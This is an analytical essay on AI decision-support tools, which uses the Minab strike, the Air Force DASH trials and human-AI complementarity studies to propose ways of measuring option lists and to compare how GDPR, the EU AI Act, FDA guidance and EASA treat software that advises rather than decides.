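The time spent reviewing each target can be much longer than the interval between strikes, because many people review targets at the same time and they begin before the first missile leaves. If a hypothetical 20 teams had worked around the clock for three days, each target could have received about 86 minutes of review. Some of the work on sites already on the list was years old.

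An average can also overstate the time spent on a particular target. Reviewers with an average of 86 minutes per target would probably spend most of their time on new or doubtful sites, and very little on one whose record had looked the same for years. Even in a long review, they would have approved the school as a target if they had only reread its record.

It is better to compare the time allowed with the time needed to find out, from fresh sources, what a building is now. Checking this school might have been quick. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If a basic search takes ten minutes, 21 people could search for 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. Some sites would need far more work, and a search that finds nothing proves little, but the schedule alone doesn't explain why nobody found this school.

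### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

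Refreshing the targets addresses the Minab failure most directly. The new software checks give staff help that some of them wrongly thought they already had, and would probably catch a school with its own website. But the checks also give staff a better reason to assume that a target is sound when the software doesn't flag it, and laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that staff will then miss more of the problems the software misses.

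The confidence scores that software gives can also be badly wrong. In 2021, an Air Force general said that an experimental Air Force targeting program had been right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence.

Maven still can't correct the official database. If a reviewer rejects a target because it is now a school, somebody has to change the record by hand, or the next planner may start from the same error.

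### Using the saved time to deliberate

Like the van planner, targeting software can give people more time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. A commander could spend the time saved on more targets or on a closer look at the same ones.

The effect of faster analysis depends partly on who sets the pace. A ship's crew with a missile approaching can't deliberate for long, and faster analysis may be the only way to give them any time to decide. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when a country launches the operation by choice. The Minab compound was a fixed site on an old list, so the hours saved could have been used for checking.

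In a 2019 position paper on AI in armed conflict, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said that faster and wider analysis of information by AI could help people comply with the law and reduce the danger to civilians. It also warned that over-reliance on this analysis could make decisions worse. The ICRC wants AI to support human judgement about the use of force without replacing it. By that standard, a person's approval is not enough if she had no realistic chance to form her own judgement. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to the US Congress in September.

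There is little evidence so far that armed forces have used AI to be more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there increased after the US introduced AI, but this doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the campaign may have changed in other ways at the same time.

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, and adds that automation also makes more strikes possible. The increase in strikes can outweigh the gain in accuracy. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but triples the total number of strikes, the number that hit the wrong place rises by half.

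The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. These agents could help a commander choose if they drafted three different campaign plans and marked the weakest intelligence in each. But if they mainly produced more strike packages, her staff would have more to approve.

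A commander can prevent the second result by setting the minimum check first and letting it limit the number of targets. Ten reviewers who spend an hour on each target can clear 240 in three eight-hour days, and the rest have to wait. Waiting is a military risk because the enemy may move its forces or use them. But she would be making that trade-off herself, instead of letting the length of the queue determine how long each check takes.

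## How to test an adviser and its user together

A commander who gives her reviewers an hour for each target needs evidence that the hour helps. Testing the software alone won't provide it. Even if nearly all the software's plans would work, her staff could pick one that wouldn't, or pick a sound plan when the software never showed them the best one. Measuring only the outcomes of decisions isn't enough either, because a bad list of options and a bad choice can lead to the same outcome but need different fixes.

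### Set loss and choice loss

Take the five routes to the hospital again, with the average delay from closures included. Route D is the best available, at 121 minutes. A planner that scores routes by speed on open roads shows A, B and C, which take 130, 132 and 136 minutes. If the driver picks B, she loses 11 minutes compared with D:

$$\underbrace{132-121}_{\text{total loss: }11} = \underbrace{130-121}_{\text{set loss: }9} + \underbrace{132-130}_{\text{choice loss: }2}$$

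Most of this loss comes from the list. The designer can reduce it by adding data on closures, allowing more slack or searching for routes that differ from one another. A clearer screen or a training course could save the driver two minutes at most. If the set loss were 2 minutes and the choice loss 9, the designer should work on the display, the explanations and the time people have to decide.

Tracking only one of the two losses can mislead. Suppose drivers pick at random from the list:

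| Routes shown | Set loss | Average choice loss | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9.0 | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| A, D, E | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Drivers given the varied list arrive more than four minutes sooner on average, even though choice loss nearly triples because the list includes a much better route that they can fail to choose. A designer who looked only at choice loss would go back to the list of near-copies.

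Choice loss can be negative when the option set is open. If a driver is shown routes A, B and C but knows about the bridge on route D and adds that route herself, her choice loss is −9 and her total loss is zero.

Both measures require a way to score every option, including the ones the adviser left out. For a small problem, a computer can score them all. For a larger one, testers can use a detailed simulator, or experts who rate plans without knowing their source. The adviser's own formula is a poor way to score options. If testers scored routes by time on open roads, the list of A, B and C would have no set loss, and a driver who added D would get a choice loss of 15 minutes despite making the best decision available.

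### What the DASH trials measured

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software in three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second and third, six companies and an Air Force team each had two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

In the third trial, in September, the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley (2026) in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

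This compares the best of several tools with people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 per cent figure had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The human participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other services' equipment. Real performance data is classified, so they worked with unclassified approximations.

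The result still has some value, because staff in a war do face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and software that can draw on every page of a briefing would help them. But the figures of 48 per cent for the staff and 97 per cent for the software are poor guides to how an experienced team would do on a familiar problem or how the software would do with messy data. Henley also doesn't say how many plans each percentage is based on, so a reader can't work out how much of the gap could be chance.

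An article in War on the Rocks explains viability as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, so a plan either passes or fails. A planner that offered routes A, B and C but left out D would score 100 per cent, because all three would pass. The viability rate doesn't measure how good the plans are, how much they differ or which one a person would choose.

A plan that passes can still need work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. The figure of under a minute excludes the time she needed to finish them. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

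### Three hundred options for each problem

The second trial, in July, had the narrower task of finding the best available weapon for a given target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 options per problem. A battle manager who had to settle all 20 problems in the same hour would have three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per option.

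DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes tools that ranked their options by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and often gave reasons. A battle manager would read only the top of the list, so the ranking in effect determines which options she considers. Testers should calculate set loss from the few options that people actually read, because she probably won't see the best weapon if the software ranks it fortieth.

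Counting options can also exaggerate how fast a tool is. Ohlund put the speedup at 16 times. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated about 400 times, from a general's estimate that the software made ten plans in eight seconds while people made three in 16 minutes. The larger figure counts every plan, so a tool could raise it by producing near-copies.

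The general, Robert Claude, added that some of the plans were not viable because of subtle faults, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's, and that one company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid before a fix that would have raised the figure above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 300 contains about 90 faulty options, whereas a battle manager who has built three plans herself at least knows what went into them.

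The trial did suggest one benefit. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a space-based sensor might do the job without endangering the aircraft. People have a set loss too when they can't think of the best option. Testers could measure how much an adviser reduces it by asking battle managers to list their options first, then counting how often the software adds a better one.

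The July trial compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality, but Henley gives no quality score for the crews that had it. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, Host (2026) writes that early reports from a follow-on experiment in May 2026 again described faster decisions and more options, but the analysis was unfinished.

### The comparisons a study needs

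A study of an adviser should include at least four conditions:

- **Person alone:** she decides without the adviser.
- **AI alone:** testers score the adviser's top option as if somebody had carried it out.
- **Both together:** she decides with the adviser's option set.
- **A differently built set:** she decides with the same display, but a different method generates the options.

If a study compares only the person alone with the pair, it can show that the adviser helps her but not that she adds anything to the adviser. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity through the losses $L_H$ of the human, $L_{AI}$ of the AI and $L_{HAI}$ of the pair. The pair achieves it when

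$$L_{HAI} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$$

The pair's answer can differ from both partners' first answers. A driver and a planner could each start with a poor route and find a better one together, but only if they aren't limited to a fixed set of options.

Comparing the adviser's options with a set built differently shows where a benefit comes from. Drivers may do better with a planner because its routes are good or because its map is clear. If one group sees the three fastest routes and another sees three varied ones on the same map, the map can't explain a difference between the groups. To test the map, the designer keeps the routes and changes the display. To test a restriction like the one in the wildfire game, the designer keeps the list and lets half the participants choose outside it.

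Such a comparison needs about 1,100 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 80 per cent correct. It needs more if each person makes many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

### The record on complementarity

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, the pair scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever partner did better alone.

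The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
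| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision before the person did, so the results are mainly about recommendations and provide little evidence about lists of alternatives. The baseline is also slightly harsh. In each experiment, the pair has to beat the partner that scored higher, and that score is a little inflated because the higher scorer is partly the luckier one.

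Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, objected that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. In those, the pair scored 0.12 above the better partner, and in studies without feedback it scored 0.17 below. The data don't rule out zero for either figure, and no study had varied the feedback itself.

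The largest contrast was for AI explanations. The pair scored 0.31 below the better partner when people got explanations without feedback, and 0.30 above it when they got explanations with feedback, although the second estimate is very uncertain. This would make sense if people need feedback to learn how often a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

Outside the laboratory, feedback usually covers only the chosen option. A driver who takes route A learns how long it took, but not how long route D would have taken. She could get better at choosing among the routes on her screen without ever discovering that the list is poor.

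Stronger models have not changed the average picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments with generative AI, and nearly all the papers were new:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results that allow the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

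The gap between −0.23 and −0.35 is small enough to be due to chance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a measure of the AI working alone, so the rest could not show whether the person added anything. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

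Averages hide some clear successes. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 classroom participants manage stock in a computer game. They had to decide how much of a product to order without knowing future demand or when deliveries would arrive, and some orders never arrived at all. A standard formula suggested an order, and in some versions a language model adjusted the suggestion and explained why. Higher scores mean more profit:

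| Who made the decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The same model, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |

People with both kinds of advice beat the model, partly because they stepped in when it didn't detect that an order was lost. Occasional guidance didn't help, which suggests that people contributed by looking at individual decisions. Everyone had at least the formula, so no group was wholly unaided. The model also suggested one order at a time instead of a set.

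Baek and colleagues also estimated how many people benefited. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers compared groups. Suppose the model alone scores 0.50, and 70 per cent of people with the model score above 0.55, compared with 30 per cent of people without it. Then at least 40 per cent of people would pass 0.55 only with the model, and they would also beat the model's own score. With a more general version of this reasoning, the researchers estimated that at least 30 to 60 per cent of people, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone.

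### Measures for a list of options

Neither these studies nor Henley's two releases on DASH measured alternatives as a set. Testers could start with four measures.

The *inclusion rate* is how often the best option is on the list. Testers should report it with the average set loss, because two planners can both include the best route on 90 per cent of trips and differ greatly on the rest. If the best route listed on those remaining trips is a minute slower than the best possible route for one planner and an hour slower for the other, their average set losses are 0.1 and 6 minutes.

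Variety is harder to score, because counting the roads that differ between routes can miss a bridge they share. Testers can address this by simulating failures and counting the options that survive. If they close the bridge shared by routes A, B and C, none of the three survives. With routes A, D and E, closing any one bridge leaves two. Testers still have to decide which failures to simulate, so people who did not build the planner should choose some of them.

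The third measure is how often people go outside the list and what happens when they do. Suppose drivers leave the list on 100 trips. On 60 of them they save five minutes each, and on the other 40 they lose ten. Most departures saved time, but together they added 100 minutes. A designer who looked only at the share that saved time would encourage drivers to leave the list more often.

The fourth is how people respond when testers tamper with the list. They can withhold a good option from a random half of the participants and record who adds it back, who asks about it and who settles for something worse. They can also plant a bad option, as the flight planning experiment did with its route between two storms. Planted options alone would reward someone who rejects everything, so testers should count rejected good options too. A standard measure of how well a person tells the two apart is

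$$d' = z(\text{share of bad options rejected}) - z(\text{share of good options rejected})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who rejects 90 per cent of the bad options but also 80 per cent of the good ones has a $d'$ of 0.4. Someone who rejects 70 per cent of the bad ones and only 10 per cent of the good ones has a $d'$ of 1.8, and is much better at telling them apart, though she lets more bad options through.

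The share of planted options affects the result. If one option in three is bad, participants soon become suspicious, whereas people who use reliable software every day may hardly check it. At a more realistic rate of one in 100, a tester needs 3,000 decisions to see how people handle 30 planted options. Airports avoid this problem by testing during normal work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was fictional. A hospital or headquarters could do something similar if the system always revealed the planted option before anyone acted on it.

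### Volunteers and trained operators

Most large experiments use volunteers because trained operators are scarce and expensive. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants. They had found no significant difference between types of participant in their 2024 analysis, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

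Specialists are more likely than volunteers to know something the software doesn't, which should make the pair stronger, but they may also be less willing to follow its advice. The medical reference service epocrates reports that reluctance to follow algorithms is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. A design that works for volunteers may therefore fail with specialists.

People with a relevant job may still lack expertise in the task being tested. The participants in the third DASH trial were military personnel, but one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. On a problem about jamming, he may have been closer to a volunteer than to a specialist. A sensible order is to use volunteers to rule out poor designs cheaply, then test the rest on trained people doing work they know.

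### Skill that fades

A two-week trial can't show what happens to people who use an adviser for years. The article in War on the Rocks warns that a staff that stops planning for itself may be unable to plan when the network fails. The article argues this without measuring it, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover whether people retain their skills.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so another change may have caused the drop, and the software pointed out growths instead of suggesting options to choose from.

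Fading skill can also make an adviser look better than it is. Suppose a driver finds the best route on 60 of 100 trips by herself and on 75 with a planner, a gain of 15. After a year of following the planner, she finds the best route on only 50 by herself but still on 75 with its help. The gain is now 25, although the planner has not improved.

To detect this, testers need to test people without the adviser, both before they start using it and months later, and compare them with a similar group that never had it. Some of these tests should require people to draw up their own options, because someone who has spent a year choosing from lists might still be good at comparing routes but have lost the ability to think of new ones.

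## What the law counts as a human decision

A driver who can no longer come up with routes herself is still legally the person who chose one. Software that advises often faces lighter rules than software that decides, so developers have a reason to say that a person makes the final choice. How much this helps them depends on the rules. Under EU data protection law, it depends on how heavily the person relies on the software, and under the EU's AI Act, on what the software is for. Under American medical-device law, it depends on whether a professional can check the reasons behind a recommendation. European aviation rules take into account who makes the decision, but they cover the software either way.

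### A score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with her, she has explicitly agreed, or EU or national law allows it. The word "solely" seems at first to exclude every AI system that only advises the person making the decision.

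SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court then sent the case back to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether national law allowed such scoring.

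The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two grounds for the ruling. The first was the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that OQ would otherwise have been left without legal protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation. Although the bank had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over the decision, the court looked for who had real authority.

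The judgment concerns credit scores, so a court would have to extend it to cover a ranked set of options, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily. Suppose a clinic's software lists three treatments and marks one as best, and doctors give the marked one in 980 of 1,000 cases. The doctors seem to draw strongly on the mark, but they might have picked the same treatments without it. To find out, the clinic could ask doctors, in a random sample of cases, to name a treatment before they see the list. If they name the marked one 97 per cent of the time, they hardly draw on the software, but if they name it 60 per cent of the time, the mark is changing hundreds of decisions.

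The reasoning fits even better when the options are people. Suppose software shows a recruiter three of 200 applicants and she is free to hire any of them. She makes a real choice among the three, but the other 197 are always rejected unless she opens the full list. The software's selection is more closely linked to the outcome here than in OQ's case, so the applicants she never saw may have the strongest claim that a machine decided about them.

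If they succeed, they can ask for an explanation of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scoring, the CJEU said that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The court suggested that the company could do this by saying how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For an applicant left off the list, that would mean saying what would have put her on it.

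In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, mainly to settle when a contract justifies an automated decision. Courts would still have to decide when advice counts as an automated decision.

### What the system is for

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers AI advisers because its definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations. The 2019 ethics guidelines had left this in doubt. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. Others have a purpose on a list that includes recruitment and the dispatch of emergency services, but not route planning for drivers.

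Having a person make the final choice does not take a system off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The developer can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system only does one of four limited tasks. The draft reads all four narrowly:

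| Exempt task | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural work | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors in it | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
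| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant law | Recommending what to do in the case |

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. A developer also can't qualify for it by putting the option generator and the ranking into separate modules, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

Removing the ranking probably wouldn't make an adviser exempt either. In one example, software that files visa documents is exempt only if it doesn't "filter out or hide documents". An adviser that shows three options out of thousands is filtering, even if it lists the three in random order. This example is the closest any of these rules come to addressing how the options are selected.

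Experiments on narrowing suggest that an adviser does less harm if the person plans first and the software then responds. Under the draft (see the second row of the table), software that flags errors in her finished plan may be exempt, but software that shows her a very different plan is not. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out the contrasting plan, which is most likely to widen her thinking.

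The line is also hard to draw. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* classify a wildfire tool as high-risk if it clearly recommends where to send staff, even though it "does not replace human decision-making". They exempt another tool that interprets weather data before a likely fire and gives commanders "preparatory intelligence" for positioning firefighters, partly because analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its output. But a commander would also confirm the first tool's recommendation, and elsewhere the draft says that developers can't get an exemption simply by adding a human. The difference seems to be that only the first tool recommends an action. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and even the final guidelines will not bind courts.

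### Oversight on paper

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. The people who oversee the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it gives recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to disregard or override that output.

Awareness is a weak protection, since the pilots who followed the software's recommendation to Hanover knew which information it used. The power to override is a stronger protection, because it is hard to reconcile with a binding list of options. A fire service could perhaps keep such a list by giving the override to a supervisor, since Article 14 protects whoever oversees the system, who need not be the person who picks from the list.

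These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. Developers who follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding duty, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

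The Omnibus also narrowed the category, so AI in a product no longer counts as a safety component if people use it solely for purposes such as convenience or non-safety "user assistance", unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exclusion probably covers a car's built-in route planner. It doesn't cover a tool that suggests where to land a damaged aircraft, although that tool also only assists its user.

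### Lists of treatments in American law

In the United States, software that advises doctors can be a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Exempt software works with medical information but does not analyse medical images or signals. The other two conditions, which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes, concern its relationship with the user:

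- It must support a health professional or give her recommendations.
- It must let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the first of these as requiring a list of options, so software that gave a single directive counted as a device. The law firm Frier Levitt reports criticism that this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. A developer might have met the rule by padding the list with two drugs that no sensible doctor would prescribe.

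In guidance revised on 6 January 2026, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The software may still legally be a device, so Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance within the same overall approach.

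Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The phrase is important because a developer who says only one option is appropriate is also claiming that no good option is missing. The developer makes this judgement first, and if she is wrong, the doctor sees a single treatment and no sign that anyone discarded another.

The revision also dropped two factors that the FDA had used to decide whether software merely supports a professional: the level of automation, including automation bias, and how little time the professional has (JD Supra, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*). Dropping the time factor seems hard to justify, because a doctor with thirty seconds can only approve a recommendation, however well the software explains it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it was unusual for the FDA to make changes this large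 without asking for public comment.

### Levels of AI in aviation

Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to aviation products. The consolidated changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave only a few articles in force for sectors like this and rely on the sector's own law for the rest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore writing rules to match the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

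EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have:

- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person. mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, an unofficial guide, explains that the person still makes every decision, whether the AI sharpens what she perceives (1A) or helps her decide (1B).
- **Level 2:** person and AI work as a team. At this level, EASA includes systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight.
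- **Level 3:** the AI runs with advanced automation, and the person may be remote or absent.

An adviser belongs at level 1B, which is a lower level but not an exemption. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements at both level 1 and level 2, and covers human factors, ethics and AI assurance. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation.

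The levels depend on who has the job of deciding. The tablet that recommended Hanover would be at level 1 whether two of the eight pilots followed it or all eight did. EASA can therefore classify a system before anyone flies with it, but the level does not show how much authority the software has in practice, which was the question in OQ's case.

### Weapons and targeting software

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It covers some decision support, since a semi-autonomous weapon can include functions that point out or prioritise targets for an operator. But a planning tool at a headquarters is not a weapon system, so the directive does not seem to cover the kind of target list that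 preceded the Minab strike. The AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The laws of war still require commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets, whether or not they use software.

### Three options, one marked as best

Suppose a tool reads a patient's written records, lists three drugs for her back pain, marks one as best and explains why. The doctor can prescribe any of them or something else. Now suppose the same layout shows a pilot three airports.

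| Rules | How they treat the marked list | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision, unless doctors draw strongly on the mark | Evidence of how doctors choose without it |
| EU AI Act | High-risk, if the tool needs outside assessment as a medical device | A different purpose |
| FDA guidance | Probably exempt | Hiding the reasons, or analysing a scan |
| EASA levels | Level 1 | Starting the diversion without waiting for the pilot |

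The same medical tool could be exempt from device regulation in the United States but high-risk under EU law. Under current EU medical-device law, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment, which brings it into the AI Act's high-risk category. In the United States, the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, says that software that lists or ranks treatments typically counts as supporting the doctor's decision.

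The mark that singles out one drug may strongly affect whether a doctor compares all three or taps the first, but it makes little legal difference. Removing it would weaken a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, because doctors would have no single answer to follow. The tool would still have the same medical purpose under the AI Act and the same level in aviation's classification, and the FDA accepts the list with or without the mark.

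A countdown has more effect on whether the law counts the decision as human. If the tool ordered the marked drug when the doctor didn't respond within ten seconds, it would be hard to describe as supporting her decision, and an order that went through while she was busy would plainly be automated. Under all four regimes, software that acts is easier to identify than software that offers a poor list.

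### Who answers for a missing option?

Suppose the best drug for the patient was a fourth one that the system did not list. None of the four regimes appears to directly require a check of whether the best option was on the list. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their developers to manage risks. This could lead a careful developer to measure set loss, but a developer could also report only the accuracy of the marked drug. The FDA's condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation concerns the drugs that the doctor sees. EASA could require tests for missing airports as part of its assurance work.

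Data protection law can impose duties on parties other than the person who makes the final choice. The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the SCHUFA judgment requires the credit agency, not just the lender, to comply with Article 22. By analogy, a company that draws up a list of options could owe duties to the people the list affects. But those duties concern automated decisions about a person and don't create a general right to a good list.

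The closest law on options an adviser leaves out concerns doctors. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the death of a man whose cardiologist had not offered him an anti-inflammatory drug. It held that a doctor must tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments, but that a responsible body of medical opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. In the court's example, a doctor judges that four of ten possible treatments are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her judgment. She is not negligent if she doesn't tell the patient about the other six.

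That rule assumes she has exercised judgement about the six. A doctor who took three drugs from a screen and never thought of the fourth has not done so. She might still have a defence if responsible colleagues would also have left it out. If they would have offered it, the software's failure to list it seems a poor excuse, particularly with an open option set, where she was free to add the drug herself. With a binding option set, the blame should shift toward the hospital that forbade her to add it.

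The patient could also try to sue the developer. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, although a court may presume part of this if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Whether an incomplete list counts as a defect is unsettled. A developer could reply that it promised a list of three reasonable drugs, that the tool produced one, and that a doctor chose from it.

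Proving harm is also difficult. The patient needs evidence that the doctor would have prescribed the fourth drug if the doctor had seen it, and that it would have worked better. The obvious place to start is a record of the options the software discarded, with their scores. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but it doesn't explicitly require the logs to include discarded options. Storing the top 50 candidates for each decision would cost very little and would let a hospital calculate set loss. It would also give an injured patient evidence against the developer, so the developer has a reason not to keep the record unless a customer or a regulator insists.
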